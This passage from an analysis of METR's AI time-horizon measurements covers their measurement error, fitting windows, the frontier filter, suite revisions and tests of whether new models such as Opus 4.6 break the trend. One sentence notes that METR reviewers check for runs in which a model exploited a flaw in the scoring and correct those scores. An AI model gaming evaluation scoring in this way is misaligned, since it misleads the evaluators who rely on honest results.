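| 16 hours | 0.86 | factor of 3.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.10 | factor of 4.4 |
| 60 hours | 1.52 | factor of 7.8 |

If the steepness were known, the standard deviation for a 12-hour horizon would be 0.62 instead of 0.78. Without tasks longer than the horizon, a long horizon with a shallow curve and a shorter horizon with a steep curve predict similar results on the existing tasks. This is one reason why using the same steepness for all models improves predictions. The calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats human completion times as exact.

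On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The same update added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had added no later model by October. A measurement above 16 hours can show that a model does well on nearly everything in the suite, but it can't place the model accurately on a scale of hours. The invented model G, at 32 hours, would also be in this range.

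Adding long tasks makes the measurement more precise. Opus 4.5's upper limit was more than four times its estimated horizon on the old suite, but only 2.3 times after the January expansion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that take people far longer than any in the original suite. Kinniment and colleagues still say in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

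### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

An error that all the models share shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, because the slope formula weights each model's value by its signed distance from the average date, and those distances sum to zero. Some of METR's conventions have roughly this effect. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, discussed them in a note for METR on the method's limitations, nine months after the first paper. METR's testers were skilled professionals, but top engineers would have been faster. Counting failed human attempts would increase the estimated task lengths, and averaging the successful times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would increase them by about 25%. Kwa thinks different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that consistency matters more than which convention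 METR uses.

In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and guesses where nobody had succeeded. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another. That shift is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling, it would move every forecast date by almost five months, but it would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

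An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line, but only slightly if it builds up evenly over the whole record. Kwa notes that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the 13 measured doublings would really be 12, and the estimated doubling time would be about 8% too short.

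The same factor-of-two error changes the estimated doubling time more when it affects only the recent measurements. Suppose the best measured horizon goes from one hour to 16 in 16 months, which is 4 doublings at 4 months each. If METR is right about one-hour tasks but overestimates 16-hour tasks by a factor of two, the real growth is 3 doublings, and the doubling time is 5.3 months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR might have misjudged the 2025 acceleration in this way, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

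ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers got the harder tasks, a bias that would work in the opposite direction. In the same example, suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. At the slower group's pace, the last horizon would be 32 hours, so the growth would be 5 doublings and the doubling time 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test this. Without that data, the finding of less than 10% covers only the errors that the reanalysis included.

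Most of the problems in METR's March note also affect the models unequally. Removing failures on short tasks had a substantial effect only on Opus 4.6, and noise in task lengths made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. These errors make the newest horizons too long relative to the older ones, so the recent trend looks too steep. But any one model has a limited effect on the trend. If Opus 4.6 were the last of 11 evenly spaced models on a line with a four-month doubling time, cutting its horizon by 36% would raise the doubling time only to 4.2 months.

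All the models attempt the same tasks, so they share some of the error from task sampling. Kwa says this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, though still not precise enough for a 10% or 20% lead to matter. But models share this error mainly with others of similar ability. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks that take people a few seconds, while Opus 4.6's depends on tasks that take them many hours. If the long tasks in the suite suit AI models unusually well, the measured horizons of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and their contemporaries will all be too high, and the fitted trend line will be too steep.

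### Turning an interval into a standard deviation

To compare measurement error with a residual, both have to be in doublings. A 95% interval covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the centre if the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, so

standard deviation = log₂(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92

For Opus 4.6, the upper limit is 12.5 times the lower one, which is 3.64 doublings, and dividing by 3.92 gives 0.93.

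| Measurement | 95% interval | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier model | factor of 2 each way | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.5, old suite | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 0.89 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 h | 0.93 |

For a suite that stops at 30 hours, the simplified calculation gives an error of 0.91 doublings at a 12-hour horizon when β is 0.41, the value for Opus 4.6. Much of the published interval's width therefore comes from the number of tasks and the lack of tasks longer than 30 hours. An error of 0.93 doublings is nearly as large as model G's residual and equals 3.7 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. An error of that size in the newest of 11 evenly spaced models would change the slope by 0.21 doublings a year.

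The interval is lopsided, which a single standard deviation doesn't show. It extends 1.2 doublings below 12 hours, to 5.3, and 2.5 doublings above, to 66. These distances correspond to standard deviations of 0.60 and 1.25 doublings. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, its results are stronger evidence against a much shorter horizon than against a much longer one. A standard deviation of 0.93 is good enough for most purposes, but it overstates the chance that the true horizon is far below 12 hours and understates the chance that it is far above, at least if the logistic curve is right.

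METR computes the interval with a bootstrap, the same kind of random resampling of task families, tasks and runs that gave the interval around the headline doubling time. In each draw, some tasks appear several times and others not at all. METR fits the logistic curve to each resampled dataset, and the interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR does this separately for each model, so two published intervals don't show how much error the models share.

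Every draw assumes a logistic curve, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape. This assumption also narrows the interval, because results on very short tasks then help locate a horizon of many hours. Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* estimated horizons without assuming a curve, using only tasks of similar length. The overall trend was similar, but the intervals were somewhat wider.

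The bootstrap also keeps the human times fixed. When ErnestScribbler included their uncertainty, the intervals widened by 14%. If the same widening applied to Opus 4.6 on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation would rise from 0.93 to 1.06 doublings, equivalent to adding an independent error of about half a doubling. Because the bootstrap draws only tasks that METR has already written, it can't show how a model would do on tasks of 40 or 60 hours.

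Finally, before the analysis starts, METR chooses the software that gives the model its tools and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and change those scores where necessary. The bootstrap starts from the final scores, so the interval does not account for the chance that a different setup would have brought out more of the model's ability, or that the reviewers misjudged a run.

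## Choosing which points go into the fit

Fitting a trend requires choosing when the record starts, which models to include, and which version of the test to use for their horizons. These choices can change the doubling time more than adding a new model does. In the example with ten earlier models, adding one with twice the expected horizon raised the slope by 0.23 doublings a year. Starting METR's trend in 2024 instead of 2019 raises its slope by 2.3 doublings a year.

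### Where the record starts

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting dates, on both its original suite (version 1.0) and the revised one (version 1.1). The last column of the table below applies each version 1.1 doubling time to Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Models since | Doubling time, suite 1.0 | Doubling time, suite 1.1 | Slope, suite 1.1 (doublings a year) | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
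|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9 | 22 h |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 | 45 h |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 | 124 h |

Cotra faced this choice in her January forecast. The long-run trend implied a longest horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at around 40 hours. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), METR reported in November that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that means a horizon of roughly 40 hours, it is closest to the projection from the trend since 2023, although it comes from a newer suite.

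Shorter windows can show when the pace changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But he thought the data were also consistent with a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by progress closer to the old pace, and he expected about 170 days per doubling over the next two years. He dated models by public release, which put o3 in 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so dating by announcement would have moved the jump to 2024.

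A one-time jump makes a short window look much steeper than a long one. With many evenly spaced models, a jump of J doublings in the middle of a window of L years adds about

1.5 · J / L

doublings a year to the fitted slope. If the underlying doubling time is 210 days throughout, a jump of one doubling gives a fitted doubling time of 184 days over six years but 147 days over two. The jump can also make a line through two periods steeper than the lines through either period alone, so doubling times for 2024 and 2025 separately don't determine the doubling time for both years together.

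*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about 10x a year. It reported a doubling every 3 months for models from 2025 and every 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and settled on 3.5 months. Doubling every 3 months gives 16-fold growth a year and doubling every 4 months gives 8-fold, so the choice of window changes the annual growth rate by a factor of two. METR's table gives nearly the same doubling times, 2.9 and 4.3 months, for models since 2024 and since 2023, so the post seems to date each window a year too late. Its author expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly.

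One reader replied that the 80% time horizons looked more like Greenblatt's jump, with stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement up to o3, and then a return to the earlier slope. Another pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was almost on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon had attracted much attention. The 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown, possibly because noise had lengthened the newest estimates, which depend more on the few very long tasks.

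The start date of the fitting window also affects what kind of progress the trend measures. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. On suite 1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5's horizon is 6.5 doublings longer. Of those doublings, 3.1 are below 30 minutes and were probably easier than the rest. A trend that starts in 2023 includes them, so extending it assumes that harder doublings will come just as fast.

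### A short window reacts faster but is noisier

If progress speeds up, a long window mixes the new pace with the old one. A short window avoids this, but the newest model has more leverage in it, so that model's measurement error shifts the fitted trend more.

Suppose that exactly one year ago progress sped up from 2 doublings a year to 3, and that a new model comes out every 0.2 years. Each measured horizon has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The table shows the results of fitting windows of different lengths, all ending with the newest model.

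| Window | Models | Leverage of the newest | Average fitted slope | Standard error of the slope | Doubling time at the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 0.52 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 4.0 months |
| 2 years | 11 | 0.32 | 2.50 | 0.24 | 4.8 months |
| 4 years | 21 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.09 | 5.5 months |

Only the one-year window gives the true slope on average, but a single fit from it is typically off by 0.60. The two-year window gives too low a slope on average, but its typical error, counting both bias and noise, is slightly smaller, at 0.55. The four-year window has a typical error of 0.84, nearly all of it bias. A window that starts well before a change in pace can therefore give a better estimate than one limited to recent models.

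A short window makes the estimated doubling time less precise, even if the trend hasn't changed. If progress had stayed at 2 doublings a year, the true doubling time would be 6 months, but about a third of one-year fits would give less than 4.6 months or more than 8.6. With four years of data, about a third of fits would fall outside 5.7 to 6.3 months.

These figures apply only if people choose the window before looking at the data. Someone who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest line will find an acceleration too often. Reporting the same few windows after every new model, as METR did in January, makes this harder to do by accident.

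### The frontier filter

METR's trend line uses a frontier filter, which keeps only models that were state of the art when they came out. On suite 1.0, 17 of the 33 models passed the filter, and on suite 1.1, 11 of 14 did. Without the filter, the trend line would depend partly on how many small or cheap models METR had tested recently, because METR also tests models such as OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

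The trouble is that the filter selects models by their measured horizons, errors included. A lucky error helps a model set a record, and that inflated record then makes it harder for the next models to pass. Suppose that models come out every 0.2 years, that the true horizon doubles every four months, and that each measurement is either half a doubling too long or half a doubling too short, with equal probability. Six models might then give these results:

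| Model | True horizon | Error (doublings) | Measured horizon | Sets a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 h | +0.5 | 1 h 25 min | yes |
| 2 | 1 h 31 min | −0.5 | 1 h 4 min | no |
| 3 | 2 h 18 min | +0.5 | 3 h 15 min | yes |
| 4 | 3 h 29 min | +0.5 | 4 h 55 min | yes |
| 5 | 5 h 17 min | −0.5 | 3 h 44 min | no |
| 6 | 8 h | −0.5 | 5 h 39 min | yes |

Every model is truly better than the one before, and the six errors average zero. But the filter passes all three lucky models and only one of the three unlucky ones, so the average error of the four that pass is +0.25 doublings.

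Over a long series, a lucky model in this example always sets a record, and an unlucky one does so only if the model before it was also unlucky. Two thirds of the records therefore come from lucky models, and the average record is 0.17 doublings too long. If the errors are 0.93 doublings, as for Opus 4.6, an unlucky model sets a record only if the three models before it were also unlucky. Eight out of nine records come from lucky models in that case, and the average record is 0.72 doublings too long.

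A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But METR's errors have grown as horizons approached the end of its task suite, so the newest records probably have the largest bias. If the last three of 11 evenly spaced records are too long by 0.56 doublings more than the earlier ones (the difference between those two averages), the fit gives a doubling time of 3.6 months when the true one is 4.0.

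The filter probably biases METR's trend less than this, because models attempt the same tasks and an error they share doesn't change which is ahead. The bias also disappears when each model is so much better than the last that it sets a record even if it scores below its true ability. It is largest when companies release models in quick succession and each is only slightly better than the one before.

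The filter also delays detection of a slowdown. If new models stop setting records, they don't enter the fit, and the line keeps its old slope. One remedy is to choose models by something other than the horizon under study, such as each company's flagship at release or the leader on an unrelated benchmark. The measurement error then doesn't influence which models enter the fit. The same choice arises with Anthropic's AECI.

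### Missing models and late results

METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. In August 2026, the page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks. The runs, six for each task, should take only about a day, but METR often has to restart some of them or fix tasks. METR publishes a result only when the model is public and it is confident in its estimate.

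The delay between a model's release and METR adding its result varies. METR added Opus 4.6 about two weeks after its release in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out later that month, but METR didn't add it until 15 April, five days after adding GPT-5.4, which came out in March. Because the trend uses release dates, a late result is placed at the model's release date and can change which other models pass the frontier filter. Suppose model 4's result in the table of six models had come out after model 5's. Model 5 would have counted as a record at first, with 3 hours 44 minutes against the previous best of 3 hours 15 minutes. It would have dropped out of the fit when model 4's result arrived, even though its own result hadn't changed.

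If measurements are missing for reasons unrelated to the models' capability, the main effect is that the fit has fewer points. Missing measurements at the top of the scale are more serious. For example, a rule that excluded every measurement above 16 hours would drop a model with a true horizon of 16 hours if it measured too high and keep it if it measured too low. The newest points would then be too low on average, and the line too flat. METR avoided this with Claude Mythos Preview by publishing the measurement with a warning.

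### When the test changes, old points move too

Suite 1.1 differs from suite 1.0 in more than its number of long tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition, the human time estimate or both for another 53. Most of the removed or changed tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by cheating. METR then retested 14 of its earlier 33 models, leaving out those that were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software around them, or had been far from the frontier.

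For seven models, METR's comparison table gives a horizon on both suites:

| Model | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 | Change (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −0.63 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +0.63 |
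| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +0.15 |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. It calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria and considers the new suite an improvement overall.

The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that doesn't show that the two estimates agree, because the interval describes how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their estimates should differ by less than the interval allows.

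Over the whole record, the doubling time remained 196 days. METR hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons in both fits, and these very old models have a lot of leverage. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before. The doubling time can therefore stay the same even when the points used to calculate it change a lot.

### Separating new tasks from new models

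METR's two trends since 2023 use different sets of models as well as different tasks. Fitting the same models on both suites isolates the effect of the tasks. A line through the seven models in the table has a doubling time of 174 days on suite 1.0 and 138 days on suite 1.1. The slope rises by 26%, as it does in METR's published figures, so the change of suite can explain nearly all of the apparent acceleration. Almost three quarters of the increase comes from the two versions of GPT-4, and the rest from the five models released in 2025.

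With the suite held fixed, adding the new model, Opus 4.6, shortens the doubling time from 138 days to 131. This fit uses Opus 4.6's original estimate of 14 hours 30 minutes, because that estimate contains the same regularization mistake as METR's January horizons. The estimate is about twice what the line through the seven models predicts.

| Fit | Doubling time | Change in slope (doublings a year) |
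|---|---|---|
| Seven models, suite 1.0 | 174 days | |
| Same seven models, suite 1.1 | 138 days | +0.55 |
| Opus 4.6 added, suite 1.1 | 131 days | +0.15 |

Progress appears to speed up by a third between the first and last rows, but nearly four fifths of that change comes from the change in the test's tasks. Opus 4.6 was a striking result, but it changed the trend much less than the revision of the test a few weeks earlier.

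METR had also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, a widely used open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check how much this mattered, it ran some models in every combination of suite and software. These are o3's horizons:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Suite 1.0 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Suite 1.1 | 116 min | 119 min |

Switching to the new tasks lengthens o3's horizon by 0.30 doublings under Vivaria and by 0.61 under Inspect. Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect shortens it by 0.27 doublings on the old suite and barely changes it on the new one, so the effect of each change depends on which is made first. Some of the variation is also due to chance differences between runs. On the old suite's tasks, o3 and GPT-4o succeeded significantly more often under Vivaria, while three other models showed no significant difference.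 METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in horizons.

All of this requires models that METR has tested on both suites and that fall within the range of both. If a model is near the top of the old suite, its horizon there is so imprecise that comparing it with its horizon on the new suite reveals little about the tasks.

### The November 2026 suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called for even longer tasks, because suite 1.1 was nearly saturated. Kinniment and colleagues presented the next version on 20 November.

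Besides longer tasks, the new suite has more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress was still exponential on some kinds of work, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

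How much progress has sped up depends on the baseline. Newsroom America and Faisal both give the original chart's doubling time as about four months, which is close to what METR found in January for models since 2023. The new figure of 3.6 months makes the slope only 11% steeper than that, but nearly twice as steep as METR's original seven-month doubling time.

The latest horizons have the same problem. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on suite 1.1, and a horizon of one 40-hour work week for GPT-6 Astra would be 1.7 doublings longer. Some of that gap could come from the change in tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 0.63 doublings between suites 1.0 and 1.1 though the model was the same, and the new suite differs more from its predecessor than suite 1.1 did. Comparing GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks would show how much of the 1.7 doublings is real progress.

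### When one model's scores change another's

In METR's standard method, each model has its own logistic curve, so a new model can't change the horizons of earlier ones unless METR also changes the tasks. But if all the curves share the same steepness, a new model's results can change that steepness and so slightly change every horizon. In an index like the ECI, new scores can also change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks.

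Rearranging the ECI's formula shows how. If a model scores s on a benchmark of difficulty D, that score alone implies a capability of

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

With α equal to 1, a score of 70% implies a capability 0.85 units above the benchmark's difficulty. If new data lower the estimated difficulty by one unit, the implied capability falls by one unit, although the score is still 70%. If the model also has scores on other benchmarks, its overall capability estimate falls by less.

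A February 2026 forecast estimated the time horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 before METR had published either. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index, re-estimated every model's capability, and used eight models that METR had already tested to convert capability into a time horizon. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead, mostly because it scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that had the highest estimated difficulty of any benchmark in the index. The two new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher, 65% to 63%.

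Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Adding them lowered the forecaster's estimate of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised the estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted horizon of 11 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither of those two had new results. Their earlier order had depended on a few benchmarks whose difficulty was still uncertain, and the scores companies chose to publish may have favoured their own models.

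To see what a new model adds to a trend fitted to an index like this, one therefore has to re-estimate the earlier models' scores with the new model's results included, fit a line to the earlier models alone, and then add the new point. The difference between the line published before the new model came out and the re-estimated line comes from the change in benchmark difficulties. Any further change when the new point is added comes from the new model's position.

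## Checking whether the new point is surprising

Before refitting a trend, compare the new model with a forecast from the old data alone. The new measurement had no influence on the old line, so the distance between them is a fair test, unlike the residual that remains after a refit. To judge whether that distance is large, divide it by the distance one would normally expect:

surprise = r / √(m² + v² + u²)

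Here r is the new model's residual from the old line, m is the model's measurement error, v is the scatter of models around the trend, and u is the uncertainty in the old line at the new release date. m, v and u are standard deviations in doublings. If progress is still on the old trend, about a third of new models will be more than 1 standard deviation from the line, and about one in 20 will be more than 2.

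The uncertainty in the line grows with the distance of the forecast from the middle of the record:

u = e · √(1/n + d²/Sxx)

The typical old residual, e, is √(SSR / (n − 2)), where SSR is the sum of the old models' squared residuals. As before, n is the number of old models, d is the new model's distance in time from their average date, and Sxx is the spread of their dates.

### Opus 4.6 against the trend up to Opus 4.5

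The old data can be seven of the 14 models that METR retested on its revised suite, the same seven as in the comparison of the two suites. They run from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. This calculation uses METR's March correction for Opus 4.5, which put its horizon at about 4.9 hours, but keeps the January horizons for the earlier models because the correction changed them less. The line fitted to these seven has a doubling time of 139 days and predicts 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. METR's corrected measurement was 12.0 hours, so the residual is +0.79 doublings.

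| Source of error | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|
| Measurement error of Opus 4.6 | 0.93 |
| Scatter around the trend | 0.31 |
| Uncertainty in the old line | 0.37 |
| Combined | 1.05 |

The old models' residuals overstate the scatter because they also contain measurement error. The typical residual is 0.60 doublings, and subtracting a typical measurement error of 0.51 in quadrature leaves a scatter of 0.31. This estimate is probably too low because the models share part of the error, and an estimate that is too low makes the new point more likely to count as surprising.

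Even so, Opus 4.6 is only 0.75 standard deviations above the old trend (0.79 doublings / 1.05 doublings). If the pace of progress had not changed, METR would still measure a horizon at least this long almost one time in four. If the correction had shortened the other 2025 models' horizons as much as Opus 4.5's, Opus 4.6 would be 0.90 doublings above the trend, still within one standard deviation.

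The prediction interval is the range where a new measurement should fall if the old trend still holds. It extends 1.96 combined standard deviations either side of the trend line, which for Opus 4.6 means from 1.7 to 29 hours. This is the range to use for judging a single measurement. Charts often show a much narrower band, which covers only the uncertainty in the line and so shows where the average of many models should be. Here that band would run from 4.2 to 11.4 hours, and Opus 4.6 would be just outside it.

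The result is a little less secure because the interval around Opus 4.6's horizon is lopsided. Using only its shorter, lower side gives a measurement error of 0.60 doublings and a surprise of 1.0. With no measurement error, the surprise would be 1.6, still below 2. The estimate of the scatter is also rough because it rests on only seven old models, so an exact test would use a wider interval.

The jump looked larger because people compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. Going from 4.9 to 12 hours in 73 days is 1.29 doublings, or a doubling time of 57 days if taken literally. The old trend already predicted about half a doubling in that time. The comparison also includes both models' measurement errors, whereas a fitted line averages over the errors of many models.

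Whether model G is surprising depends almost entirely on the measurement error. G was one doubling above a line from which models A to F typically differ by only 0.25 doublings. If METR could measure G as precisely as the other models, G would be 2.9 standard deviations above the forecast. But G's horizon is 32 hours and the task suite stops at 30, so the measurement error is about 1.1 doublings, which puts G only 0.9 standard deviations above the forecast.

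A model can pass this test even when the trend has changed. If the pace of progress had doubled on the day Opus 4.5 came out, Opus 4.6 would have been about 0.5 doublings above the old line, or half a standard deviation. A real one-off jump of one doubling would cross the upper limit of the prediction interval only about one time in six.

### Testing every release

Suppose METR measures ten frontier models in a year and progress stays exactly on trend. If each model has a 5% chance of landing outside its prediction interval, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Checking three measures for each model, such as the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon and the ECI, would raise that chance to 79% if the measures were independent. They aren't, so the true chance is between 40% and 79%.

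Commentators also write about the model that stands out rather than one chosen at random, and the highest of ten on-trend models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the line. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations instead of 1.96. With an error like Opus 4.6's, a model would need a horizon almost eight times as long as the forecast to reach that threshold, so the test would miss nearly every real change.

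Leaving out the measurement error creates far more false alarms. For Opus 4.6, the scatter and the uncertainty in the line together give a standard deviation of 0.48 doublings. Someone who flagged anything more than two of these standard deviations from the line would wrongly flag more than a third of on-trend models.

### Walking forward through 2025

A walk-forward check shows how a test would have performed in the past. The analyst fits the line using only the data available at an earlier date, forecasts the next model's score, and records the result, then adds that model and repeats. If the test would have flagged several breaks that later models didn't confirm, the latest flagged break deserves less weight. Anthropic has run a walk-forward analysis of its own index.

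The table shows a small version of this check for 2025. It uses METR's original suite, the only one available until January 2026, and starts with four models that set records: two versions of GPT-4, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It leaves out several models from 2024, so the results are approximate. The last column uses measurement errors of 0.89 doublings for Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for the rest, and sets the scatter to zero because the old residuals are no larger than measurement error alone would produce.

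| New model | Forecast | Measured | Residual (doublings) | Surprise, old residuals only | Surprise, with measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61 min | 94 min | +0.61 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 99 min | 110 min | +0.16 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 114 min | 138 min | +0.27 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 178 min | 162 min | −0.14 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 177 min | 289 min | +0.71 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

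Judged by the old residuals alone, o3 was close to the threshold for a surprising result and Opus 4.5 crossed it. With measurement error included, neither was unusual. But four of the five residuals are positive, and so is the one for Opus 4.6. Several modestly positive residuals can together be evidence of a faster trend even when no single one is, and testing for that requires comparing slopes.

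People also warned of a slowdown. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. One reader called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right that models would miss that target. But GPT-5's 50% horizon was slightly above the ordinary trend, so the results did not show that progress had slowed.

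An 8-hour horizon for GPT-5 would have been a real surprise. It would have been 2.1 doublings above the forecast, which is 2.3 standard deviations even with a measurement error as large as Opus 4.5's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a horizon that long by August 2025.

### Other benchmarks and the dispute over Opus 4.5

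Other benchmarks can help distinguish a lucky measurement from a better model. A model that is ahead of the trend should also be ahead on most unrelated tests, while one that got a long time horizon because METR's suite happened to suit it should look ordinary on them.

In December 2025, a commentator used this argument against METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). The commentator calculated that the model was about a month ahead of schedule overall on other benchmarks, and converted that lead into a time horizon of 190 to 210 minutes. They therefore called METR's estimate the outlier and warned people against updating too much on it.

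The warning was reasonable, but "outlier" was too strong. METR's figure was only about half a doubling above the commentator's, less than its measurement error of 0.89 doublings. The commentator's estimate was also close to the walk-forward line's 177 minutes. The other benchmarks and the old trend therefore agreed, and METR's measurement was too imprecise to rule out either.

In January 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on its revised task suite was even higher, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The upper end of the interval moved closer to the estimate, so very long horizons became less plausible even though the estimate rose. A forecast that better tasks would lower the horizon to about 200 minutes would have been wrong.

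However, the other models' horizons also changed, and Opus 4.5 no longer looked unusual. Its horizon was 1.07 doublings longer than GPT-5's on the old suite, but only 0.58 doublings longer on the new one. If we leave Opus 4.5 out of the seven-model line, the other six models' new horizons predict 4 hours 47 minutes for it, only 0.16 doublings below METR's new figure. The commentator was right that Opus 4.5 was close to the general trend but wrong about the trend's level, because the old suite gave GPT-5 a shorter horizon than the new one did.

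The evidence from outside METR's suite is mixed for Opus 4.6 and its successors. *METR Time Horizons* checks the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 against the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that the index's growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024. This supports a change over two years but is weak evidence about any one model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports METR's later finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

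Sometimes a test can only rule out a large shortfall. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. Without an upper limit, the results would also be consistent with a model far above the trend.

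Data from real work are less favourable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons derived from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect a residual, because it would shift the forecast and the measurement equally. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark trends as trends in useful work, although people may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the growth.

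### The 80% horizon is not a second measurement

METR publishes an 80% time horizon alongside the 50% one, and many people use it to check a surprising result. Under METR's logistic curve, the two differ by

log₂(50% horizon) − log₂(80% horizon) = 1.39 / β

where β is the steepness of the success curve and 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. If all models had the same β, the gap would be the same for all of them, and a model's residual would be identical on both plots. The 80% horizon would then add no information.

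METR estimates a separate steepness, β, for each model, so the 50% and 80% horizon plots can disagree, but only because β differs between models. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.41, which puts the 80% horizon 3.4 doublings below the 12-hour 50% horizon, at about 1 hour 10 minutes. Readers noticed that this was close to the existing 80% trend and took it as a sign that noise had inflated the 12-hour figure.

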